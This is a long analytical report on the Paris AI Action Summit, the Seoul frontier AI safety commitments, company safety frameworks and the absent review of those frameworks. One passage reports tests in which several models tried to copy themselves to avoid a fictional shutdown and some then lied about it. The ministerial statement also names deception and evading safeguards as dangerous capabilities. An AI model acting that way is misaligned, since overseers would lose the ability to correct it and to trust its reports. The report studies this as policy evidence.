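# The Paris AI Action Summit and the Seoul frontier AI safety commitments

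## What the Seoul summit left for Paris to do

The AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was the third in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom began the series at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 with a meeting on frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second meeting in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. There, sixteen AI companies promised to publish, by the Paris summit, an account of how they would manage severe risks from their models. Governments also took on work with the same deadline.

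Much of that list goes back to Bletchley. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models might do serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also backed a scientific report on those risks, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants thought that the companies' voluntary promises would eventually need backing in law or regulation.

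Seoul did not provide that footing, but it did make the voluntary promise much more specific. Before Bletchley, the British technology secretary had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and six of them did so on 27 October 2023. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes "responsible capability scaling", an idea officials put forward the same day, in which a company says in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work. The Seoul commitments adopted this idea and set a date for it.

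### The company commitments

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. Samsung Electronics and Naver signed from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened (MLex, 2025).

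AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The opening passage commits each company to publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France". A safety framework is a company's published account of how it assesses severe risks from its models, where it sets limits, and what it does when a model reaches one. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V cover identifying and managing risk, VI covers accountability, and VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders.

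Three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already met the promise to produce a safety framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reported that thirteen other companies still had to produce one.

The main commitments are in paragraphs II to IV. In paragraph II, the companies agreed to set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk from a model intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". They also agreed to check whether a model had crossed a threshold and monitor how close it was to doing so. They had to explain how they chose each threshold and give specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. A company could define a threshold by the model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it was possible to tell whether the model had crossed it.

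Paragraph III covers mitigations, the measures that keep risk within those limits. Its examples are changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of the model. Under paragraph IV, the companies had to set out what they would do if a model reached a threshold. They would keep developing and deploying it only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation could achieve that, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

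The words "unless adequately mitigated" allow a company to find that its model has a dangerous capability, add safeguards, conclude that they are adequate, and release the model in full compliance with the text. The company is obliged to stop only if it judges its own safeguards to be inadequate.

The commitments give outsiders a loosely defined role. The companies were to set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". Nine of the original sixteen companies had their headquarters in the United States, so this part of the scheme depended heavily on the interest of a single administration. In paragraph VII the companies promised public transparency, except where it would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were still to share such details with trusted actors,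 again as appropriate. In paragraph VIII they agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. Read literally, paragraph VIII allows a company to comply by stating that nobody outside takes part.

### What a company was expected to publish

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a later edition of the report that Bengio chairs, describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of safety frameworks. In these commitments, a company promises to take a certain measure if a model turns out to have a certain capability. The following invented example shows what an entry in such a framework might look like.

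- Capability: the model helps people without scientific training to produce a biological weapon.
- Threshold: volunteers with no laboratory background who use the model complete at least twice as many steps of a harmless stand-in task as volunteers who have only a search engine.
- Test: a controlled trial before release, with a repeat after any major upgrade.
- Response: if the model crosses the threshold, the company keeps it in-house, tightens security around the weights and adds safeguards. Outside testers then spend a month trying to defeat those safeguards. If they succeed, the company does not release the model, and it stops further training until it has safeguards that hold.

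The capability and the threshold correspond to paragraph II, the safeguards to paragraph III and the decision rule to paragraph IV. The model is assessed twice, first without its safeguards and then with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this sequence is common in real frameworks.

Even in this simple example, a lot depends on choices that the Seoul text leaves to the company, such as setting the figure at twice as many steps rather than one and a half times as many, or deciding that a month of attempted break-ins is enough. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the commitments as close to the best one could hope for, short of every company adopting one specific policy. But it notes that they do not settle what matters most, which is where the thresholds lie and whether the mitigations suffice. It also criticizes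 the text for omitting companies' internal use of their own models, which may carry much of the risk if AI systems are doing AI research.

Real frameworks have often been less specific than the invented entry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

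### What governments had promised

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 states and an EU representative agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The text is in the Australian Government's collection of the summit's government documents, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China sent representatives to Seoul but is not among the signatories listed in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

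The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify their own thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without appropriate mitigation. They also planned to define the model capabilities that could create such risks, and they described two. One is the ability to give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. The other is the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without human approval.

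The ministers' promise was worded more weakly than the companies'. They stated "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, but did not say who would draft or consider the proposals, and did not commit to agreeing on a number. Much was still undecided as the summit approached. In *AI risk thresholds*, a brief published before Paris, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, first asked governments to agree that international thresholds were needed at all. It then asked for interim thresholds in words, which experts could later turn into measurable benchmarks, and for common definitions of basic terms such as "frontier AI" and "evaluation".

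The timing was also awkward. Under paragraph II, the companies' thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements" to which their home governments are party, and thresholds agreed between governments would have been an obvious example. But the governments' proposals and the companies' frameworks were due at the same time, so the companies had to write their limits before any shared ones existed. In the end, the governments brought no agreed thresholds to Paris.

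An interim version of Bengio's report came out just before the Seoul summit, and the ministers looked forward to the final version ahead of the French summit. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, provided the secretariat. The final International AI Safety Report appeared on time, in January 2025.

Governments also expected their AI safety institutes to keep working together. In the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU shared an ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety, and said they intended to coordinate their work and report progress. The ministers added plans to share evaluation datasets and develop safety testing guidelines together. None of these plans had a date. The institutes and equivalent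 offices of nine countries and the European Commission launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), cites the Statement of Intent as its basis.

| Item | Who promised it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The sixteen original signatories | By the Paris summit |
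| Proposals on severe-risk thresholds | Ministers of 27 states and the EU, as an ambition | Before the Paris summit |
| Full International AI Safety Report | Bengio's writing group, with the UK AI Safety Institute as secretariat | Before the Paris summit |
| Joint work by the AI safety institutes | Leaders of ten countries and the EU, and the ministers | No fixed date |

### Nobody to check the work

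The companies' promise had a clear deadline, and it is easy to check whether a company has published a document. It is harder to judge whether the document fulfils the promise, and nobody at Seoul took responsibility for doing so. The commitments set no common format that would let readers compare the frameworks, provide for no official body to review them, and attach no consequence to a missed deadline or an empty document. Paragraph VI, on accountability, concerns internal governance and has companies assign roles and resources within their own organisations.

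There was no stocktake, which is an official, collective review of who has delivered on a commitment and how well, with a public result. This led to a practical worry, raised in the forum post, that a company might publish a basically meaningless framework and nobody would notice, because people had paid little attention to what the existing ones said.

There were already grounds for the worry. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let the UK's institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Bengio, more cautious, welcomed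 the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them, in the UK Government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, which announced the commitments.

A public promise can put pressure on companies even without an inspector. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Some of the people involved also assumed that the companies would discuss their frameworks in Paris. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, said in the same press release that he looked forward to doing so alongside other companies. Before the Paris summit, GovAI and the UK's institute held a conference in November 2024 at which companies gave detailed updates on their frameworks.

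The informality may have helped to secure the signatures. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from January 2025, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues argued that the lack of formal structures had encouraged countries to take part, since each host could shape its own summit. They also saw a drawback in the lack of a permanent secretariat, which they suggested could track commitments between meetings. In the same month, GovAI's Dennis, Clifford and colleagues proposed in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that the summits become the main international forum for following up the company commitments, where companies would update participants on their frameworks.

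These were recommendations, and they came only weeks before the Paris summit. There was no secretariat, so any review of the frameworks would depend on the host putting it on the agenda. Britain and South Korea had secured the company commitments, which did not require France, as host, to examine what the companies produced.

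## How France turned a safety summit into an action summit

France at first planned to review what the companies had produced. On 19 July 2024, two months after Seoul, Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that she wanted no further voluntary commitments from companies, but that "we should take stock of what has been agreed". She said France had replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title because talking about safety focused people on risks and held them back, and because after two summits governments had to show that they were not meeting for the sake of it.

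By mid-2024, the French plan included both the stocktake and the shift from safety to action. By February 2025, the shift had grown into five work tracks, a week of events and more than €100 billion in investment announcements, while the stocktake amounted to one sentence in the press kit.

### The French case against a safety agenda

Before the Paris summit, South Korea had already dropped the word "safety" from the name of its own summit and made innovation and inclusion core themes, as Pouget (2024) noted in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*. France went much further, for reasons that predated the summit. Pouget, then a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, wrote that the French government signed declarations about grave dangers from AI while playing those dangers down. France had also nearly caused the EU's AI Act to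 fail by trying to weaken the new rules for powerful models.

Much of the French thinking came from a national commission on AI, which Bouverot co-chaired and which reported to Macron in March 2024. According to Pouget, the commission largely dismissed catastrophic risks as hype. It also suspected that talk of such risks helped justify rules that would keep newcomers out of the market and leave AI to the already dominant companies, most of them American. Its main example was an American executive order that required US providers of computing infrastructure to tell their government when foreigners used it to train powerful models. The commission saw the order as a way to slow foreign competitors, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination.

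This argument has two weaknesses. Pouget observed that the United States had also imposed reporting duties on its own AI companies, which does not fit well with a purely protectionist motive. And a rule can favour large incumbents even when the risk behind it is real, so the commission's suspicion about motives did not settle whether the risk existed. Pouget thought the French message of openness could appeal to many countries, since most worried more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. To win them over, though, France would have to offer its own way of handling the risks instead of denying them, and show that it was not just protecting French companies. The obvious company to protect was Mistral AI, then worth about $2 billion, which had signed the Seoul commitments.

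### Five tracks

The official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes how the organisers prepared the meeting. Five envoys under Bouverot each ran a working group, and more than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part from the summer of 2024. A steering committee of about 40 countries and international institutions met five times. India co-chaired the summit and helped lead the governance working group.

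| Track | Envoy | What the organisers planned |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Martin Tisné | A global platform for shared data, open models and citizen participation |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | A network of observatories to track AI's effects on jobs, and talks between employers and unions |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Showcases of useful applications, copyright and pay for creators, lower energy use |
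| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Scientific consensus, open technical tools and common standards for safety and security |
| Global governance of AI | Henri Verdier | A survey of existing initiatives and a framework to connect them |

Poupard's track covered frontier safety. Its working group included more than 20 states, the European Commission, about 50 civil society organisations and some 30 companies. The organisers reasoned that work on a scientific consensus had started at Bletchley, so the next step was to build safety tools that anyone could use and to agree on standards. Their list of risks included cyberattacks, malicious use, manipulated information and discrimination. The promise to take stock of the leading companies' voluntary commitments came near the end.

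After such a review, Bouverot wanted to turn the commitments into standards and have companies publish where they stood against them. She suggested this when her interviewer at the Washington AI Network remarked that "voluntary" basically meant that nobody was checking, which she agreed was a problem. She thought public test results would help too, except for national security tests, which each country would want to keep to itself. This was more demanding than anything in the Seoul text, which let companies choose their own format and thresholds.

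The track's description did not mention that an AI system might escape human control. This was a substantial omission, because ministers in Seoul had named the ability to evade human oversight as one of two dangerous capabilities for governments to work on. Bouverot defended it in an interview shortly before the summit, saying "There's no evidence of that risk today". She recalled that Bletchley had taken place at the height of the excitement about ChatGPT and similar tools, when "there was a bit of a science fiction moment", and said the worldwide conversation had since moved on to tangible effects. She also wrote of a shift from science fiction to reality in her introduction to the press kit, and told French deputies that people who tried AI for themselves came to see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks.

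In context, the phrase was mostly a comment on the public mood of 2023. Her statement about evidence is harder to defend. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had reported that several leading models tried to copy themselves to another server when a fictional scenario threatened them with shutdown. Some then lied about it. The tests were contrived, the attempts failed, and the results do not show that any model could escape its developers. But they were evidence about the risk, and the trust track would have been a natural place to debate how strong that evidence was.

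### A thousand guests

The summit grew along with its agenda. Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an account by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. About 30 governments took part in Seoul. A few weeks before the Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues reported that France had invited about 90 countries. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries came, by CSIS's count.

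Events ran from 6 to 11 February. Scientists met on the first two days, and a cultural weekend followed. On 10 February a large forum opened at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in central Paris. The organisers expected its talks and round tables to deal largely with what AI could offer. Heads of state and government met there the next day, while companies and investors gathered at Station F, a start-up campus. In a half-day exercise, 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists were to rehearse their response to cyber crises involving AI.

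### What the organisers wanted

Bouverot first defended the wider agenda by arguing that most of the world had no part in AI or in the talks about it. She told the Washington AI Network that the summit should not be a conversation "for the happy few". She said that people in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia had told her wherever she travelled that they needed practical training and access to computing power and data. She thought a summit about frontier models and adversarial testing would mean little to ordinary citizens, but that they could see the point of AI that helped to detect cancer. According to the AI Action Summit press kit, only seven countries belonged to all the major international initiatives on AI, while 119 belonged to none.

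In the same press kit, Tisné complained that a few private companies were making most of the progress in AI. He wrote that this widened the gap between those who controlled AI and those who merely used it, and left many states with no leverage over a critical technology. He also said that useful work, for example on cancer, was not getting done because public-interest projects were scattered and short of data.

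A third strand was present harms. The organisers cited a forecast that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023, and called its path unsustainable. Bouverot also raised energy use in an article before the summit, asking for less wasteful models and new standards. She was more relaxed about jobs. She expected some to disappear, others to appear and perhaps 80% to change, and considered Germany's high-level talks with unions a good way to manage the change. She still wanted to address risks. In French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'*, she said that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks" as well as steer AI towards good outcomes.

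At home, the economic motive was much plainer. On 5 February 2025, Bouverot told the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee that the summit had a clear economic goal, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI (*Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). When a deputy asked what concrete result she hoped for, she said the purpose was too broad to reduce to one point, then repeated that goal. She said France and Europe would take a "third way", distinct from those of the United States and China, with smaller open-source models that were designed for specific uses and needed less computing power and energy. Neuillé (2025), in *From Safety To Action*, likewise expected Macron to use the summit to promote French leadership on AI.

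Open-source models can serve both the economic goal and the goal of including poorer countries, because anyone can download and adapt them. But the two goals do not always coincide. If a French company competes with an American one, a hospital in Nairobi gains some choice but still depends on a foreign supplier. Macron's priority was clear in his foreword to the press kit, where he called the future of AI a matter of "sovereignty and strategic independence". He wanted to support French talent and businesses so that France and Europe would lead.

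### January 2025

Three events in the month before the summit made that economic aim more urgent. Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January and within days revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety, then issued his own order against policies he considered barriers to American innovation. On 21 January he announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure in the United States. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at what seemed a far lower cost. BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* called it a "seismic" shift for the industry.

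According to the Assemblée nationale's record, the committee's chairman opened the 5 February hearing with Stargate and DeepSeek, and a few deputies came back to them. One asked whether France could hope to attract investment on Stargate's scale. Bouverot saw DeepSeek as good news for the French strategy because it suggested that newcomers could compete through open-source development without vast budgets. But Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking in a personal capacity, pointed out that DeepSeek had not published all its data, so its model was not fully open source. Benoît Tabaka of Google France said that DeepSeek's announced costs were probably too low.

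France had begun changing its summit before the American election, so it did not do so to suit the new president. Bouverot had explained the new title in July 2024, and the working groups had been meeting since that summer. At the hearing, a deputy from the far-right Rassemblement National asked about the word "efficient" in the title of one of the round tables, because Trump had recently set up a department of government efficiency under Elon Musk. Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the titles well before the previous fortnight, and not for political reasons.

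After January 2025, the summit had to compete with Stargate, the $500 billion AI infrastructure project announced in the United States. To show that Europe was still in the race, France needed an investment figure that could be compared with it.

### €109 billion for France

In a television interview on 9 February, the eve of the summit, Macron announced €109 billion (about $112 billion) of investment in AI in France over the coming years and described it as the French equivalent of Stargate, according to CGTN's *Macron unveils 109 billion-euro AI investment for France* (2025). The money was to come from the United Arab Emirates, large American and Canadian investment funds, and French companies. Most of it would pay for data centres, and the Emirati share would be €30 billion to €50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025). On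 those figures, Emirati investors would provide roughly 28% to 46% of the total.

Macron described the 109 billion euros announced for AI as private investment, foreign and French, in his speech closing the first day of the summit. The French government published the speech as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The figure was the total that many investors said they intended to spend over several years, and it covered partnerships with large French companies as well as buildings and chips. Some headlines wrongly suggested that the French state would pay, among them Geo News' *France to invest 109bn euros in AI, Macron announces at Paris summit* (2025).

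In the speech, Macron argued that the French total was "at the right scale" given the size of the two economies. The arithmetic holds, since the total was about 22% of Stargate's and France's economy is about a tenth the size of America's. But Stargate was one project, while the French total combined the plans of investors across a whole country. That month the Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a French think tank, based its target on computing capacity instead. It suggested that France aim for at least a tenth of American AI computing capacity, or about 5 to 6 gigawatts by 2028, and estimated that this would cost €250 billion to €300 billion, more than twice what Macron had announced.

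The rest of the speech was largely a sales pitch. Macron told the investors that France had 35 sites ready for data centres and plenty of low-carbon nuclear electricity, of which it had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. He answered Trump's slogan for American oil, "drill, baby, drill", with "plug, baby, plug". He promised to speed up permits with the methods France had used to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral after the 2019 fire, and said that Europe would simplify its rules and synchronise with the rest of the world. He urged European companies to buy European AI. He also urged investors to choose Europe and France for AI, saying that "this is exactly what this summit is about".

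Macron left discussion of regulation and the public interest to the leaders' session the next day, and did not mention frontier risks or the Seoul commitments. CSIS noted that when he described a European model of AI, he spoke of copyright, human creativity and the protection of children, but not of fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, the ideas on which the EU had built its AI policy since 2020.

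### InvestAI and the European total

On 11 February, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a still larger plan worth €200 billion. The Commission's part was €50 billion. The AI Champions initiative, a group of more than 60 European companies and investors, pledged the other €150 billion, as CSIS explains. The plan included €20 billion for four "gigafactories", very large computing centres where developers could train the biggest models.

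The French and European totals may overlap, since both consisted mainly of private plans, so adding them together would be unwise. Neither total measured money already spent.

| Announcement | Sum | Who was to pay | What the sum counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in France | €109 billion | Emirati, North American and French investors | Private plans over several years, mostly for data centres |
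| InvestAI | €200 billion | €150 billion from companies and investors, €50 billion from the Commission | Private pledges plus planned EU funds |
| Current AI | $400 million | Governments, foundations and technology companies | Initial pledges to a public-interest partnership |

### Current AI

Bouverot had said in July 2024 that public-interest AI was supposed to be the summit's main achievement. The result was Current AI, a partnership that Tisné founded and Macron launched on 11 February. Current AI's announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists the core partners as the French government, Google, Salesforce and four philanthropic bodies (the AI Collaborative and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations). Eight other countries joined as partners, including Germany, Switzerland, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria.

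Current AI was meant to pool donors' money and make grants for things that many people need but no single company has much reason to give away. It planned to work on datasets for fields such as health and education, open standards and software tools, and ways to audit AI systems and measure their social and environmental effects. The organisers wanted any state or organisation to be able to reuse the results, though some data would stay under controlled access.

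Bouverot's favourite precedent was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind could train it because biologists had spent decades depositing their findings in a public database. In a hypothetical case closer to the summit's themes, a grant might pay a university in Nigeria to record and label several thousand hours of medical conversation in Hausa. The university would publish the recordings with the patients' consent, and a local company would use them to build a tool that takes notes for doctors. A health ministry in neighbouring Niger could then adapt the same data without paying for new recordings or waiting for an American company to support Hausa.

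Fortune (2025) described the $400 million as an initial endowment, but Lomas, in *Google-backed public interest AI partnership launches with $400M+ for open ecosystem building*, described it as pledges. Current AI said it aimed to raise a total of $2.5 billion over five years, whereas Lomas wrote that the $2.5 billion would be on top of the initial $400 million. Bouverot expected governments to provide half of the funding, and industry and philanthropy a quarter each. If the target was $2.5 billion in total, governments would have had to provide $1.25 billion.

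By July 2026 the partnership was a nonprofit with the more ambitious purpose of building a free public alternative to the models of the largest technology companies, according to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Seventeen months into its five-year plan, Current AI still had $400 million committed, 16% of its target, and had apparently added little since the first day. The $400 million is a respectable budget for datasets and open tools, but very small for an organisation that hopes to offer an alternative to companies whose individual data centres cost billions.

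Even at launch, the €109 billion for France was about 280 times Current AI's pledges. The comparison is a little unfair, because investors in data centres expect a return and donors do not. The organisers had justified the new agenda largely by citing the needs of countries with no AI industry, but nearly all the money went to building one in France and the rest of Europe.

### Did a wider agenda have to push safety aside?

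The organisers could reply that they had added four tracks alongside safety and removed nothing. Dennis and colleagues, writing in January, saw some merit in this argument. A broader summit could bring in emerging AI powers such as India, raise the profile of the series and make room for questions such as how to share AI's economic benefits. Safety remained a core part of the trust track. But they also worried that the new subjects might dilute the focus on safety and weaken the follow-up to the safety commitments. They preferred a series that concentrated on the trustworthiness and safety of advanced AI, since no other international forum dealt exclusively with that subject.

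The Seoul summit is good evidence that a broad agenda alone does little harm to safety commitments. Its organisers had added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and it still produced the most specific safety promises of the series. But Seoul, unlike Paris, had a co-host, Britain, that had been pressing companies for safety policies since before the Bletchley summit.

The wider agenda also brought the diplomatic benefits its defenders expected. France had courted China for months. Macron and President Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration on AI governance in May 2024, and Bouverot's team visited Beijing that November. China, which had stayed out of the Seoul declaration, signed the Paris statement. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* called Macron's ambition to widen the agenda commendable, though it also raised the question, in its title, of whether the world was saying goodbye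 to AI safety. It is less clear how much the signatures did for safety, since the official text has signatories merely "note" the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits.

The summit's breadth caused some difficulties. Agreement is harder to reach among 100 countries than among 30, and nobody could follow all five parallel tracks. But lack of time does not convincingly explain why there was no stocktake of the sixteen companies' frameworks. A review, or even a table of which companies had published a framework, would have taken perhaps an hour of a two-day summit. Bouverot had wanted a stocktake, one was promised in the press kit, and the trust group had governments, companies and independent experts in the same room.

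A better explanation is that France had little reason to press companies on their Seoul commitments. Its own AI commission had treated alarm about frontier models as a cover for American market power, so the French state was unlikely to make those commitments the summit's centrepiece. It was also courting the companies it would have had to examine. Google was a founding funder of Current AI, Microsoft had promised €4 billion of investment in France the year before, and Mistral was the country's best hope of a national champion. All three had signed in Seoul. A public table of late or empty frameworks might have embarrassed any of them in the hall where Macron was asking investors to choose France.

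The two agendas could still have been combined. Markus Anderljung, one of Dennis's co-authors at GovAI, suggested that countries could promise to follow good safety practice in exchange for help with AI. Current AI's work on auditing might have extended to severe risks. But someone with authority would have had to insist on such links, and the people who cared most about frontier risk were mostly at side events elsewhere in Paris. CSIS reports that many of the companies that signed in Seoul had published a framework as promised, but none presented it on the summit's stage, where they talked about innovation and showed off new products.

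## The company safety frameworks and the missing stocktake

The closest thing to a collective review of the companies' frameworks was a meeting near San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024, less than three months before the Paris summit. The UK's AI Safety Institute and GovAI brought together about 100 people for a day and a half to discuss how to write the frameworks and put them into practice. In *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, its September announcement of the meeting, the British government had promised companies a chance to "take stock and share ideas". Bouverot had used much the same phrase in July to describe France's plans for Paris.

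### A closed workshop in San Francisco

The organisers built the agenda around the Seoul commitments, and their call for submissions, in UK AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, followed the text almost paragraph by paragraph. They asked how current tests might miss risks (paragraph I), who should set thresholds and how anyone could check that a threshold was adequate (paragraph II), and which models needed which level of security (paragraphs III and IV). They also asked what companies should tell the public and what they should tell only governments. Signatories could bring a draft framework for criticism. The organisers also asked what help companies needed if they had not yet built a frontier model or written a framework, so they probably expected some signatories to struggle.

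With small changes, this list could have served as the questionnaire for a stocktake, but the conference had a different purpose. Its main audience was employees working on the commitments at the signatory companies, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024), a freedom-of-information reply from the British technology ministry. In a further reply, DSIT described the event as closed and named more than 40 outside bodies whose researchers were invited. These included the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the EU AI Office and the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of large technology companies.

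GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes an "academic-style" conference with presentations on 51 accepted papers, which produced debate, several areas of consensus and ideas for further research. GovAI also gave some of the companies feedback on their frameworks. The conference and the feedback may well have improved the frameworks. But the conference took place eleven weeks before the deadline, so it could not establish which companies had met it.

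In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues at GovAI called the conference a checkpoint and proposed that the summits serve that purpose instead, before a wider audience. They thought that securing the existing commitments might matter more than strengthening them, because demanding too much during the change of US administration could drive participants away. They expected regular updates at the summits to expose the companies to public scrutiny and hoped that Chinese developers such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance would sign too.

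A weakness of the proposal was that companies would be reporting on themselves, and a company with nothing to report could decline to speak. An official would still have needed to read out the names of the companies that had not reported.

### What happened in Paris

Shortly before the summit, MLex was still expecting "important updates" to the Seoul commitments. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote afterwards in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the programme had excluded any follow-up from the companies that promised frameworks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, reported in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that presentations of the frameworks took place off-site, "hastily organised by participating organisations in hotels around Paris".

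Ó hÉigeartaigh is the only source for the detail about the hotels. He had a stake in the matter, since he supported the Bletchley agenda and had recently joined GovAI's board. Campos and Touzet were also disappointed advocates of that agenda. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* describes the week by day rather than by session, so it can neither confirm nor refute their claim about the programme. The CSIS finding that no company presented its framework on the summit's stage offers some independent support. The only known record from the organisers is the promise of a review in the press kit.

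Some fairly official discussion of the commitments did take place that week. At 10 a.m. on 10 February, the summit's opening day, a one-hour panel considered what the Seoul commitments had achieved and how to turn early voluntary steps into real accountability. *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a notice from the European technology policy think tank interface, lists among the speakers Takuo Imagawa, a Japanese vice-minister, and Sara Hooker of Cohere, a signatory company. It is unclear whether the panel was part of the main programme.

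The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, scheduled a ninety-minute public discussion at the École normale supérieure for the next day, when heads of state and government were meeting at the Grand Palais. ENS-PSL's *Securing the Future of AI* (2025) describes the subject as how to bring different safety frameworks into line when there was little consensus on what one should contain. A few days earlier, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and the UK's institute had run an official side event on thresholds, which the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) describes.

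"Official" had a loose meaning here. The Boston Global Forum's *Paris AI Action Summit* includes the organisers' charter, which let outside groups apply for recognition of their own events. A session could therefore carry the summit's label without being part of the governments' business.

Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, went too far when he wrote that the theme of creating and improving voluntary commitments "wasn't present at all in Paris". People discussed the frameworks in several rooms, and even Campos and Touzet thought the side events showed a year's progress in research on managing AI risk. But none of these accounts describes governments reviewing the signatories one by one or publishing a result, so in that narrower sense the stocktake did not happen.

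### Who had delivered

The companies had done better than the lack of attention might suggest. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve published frameworks by March 2025. Its similar analysis in August 2024 covered only three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Several of the nine new documents came out in the run-up to the summit. Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, praised those from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and noted that every leading company investing billions of dollars in AI now had a voluntary framework. xAI's framework was still a draft in March.

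| Position in METR's lists | Original sixteen signatories | Joined on 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |

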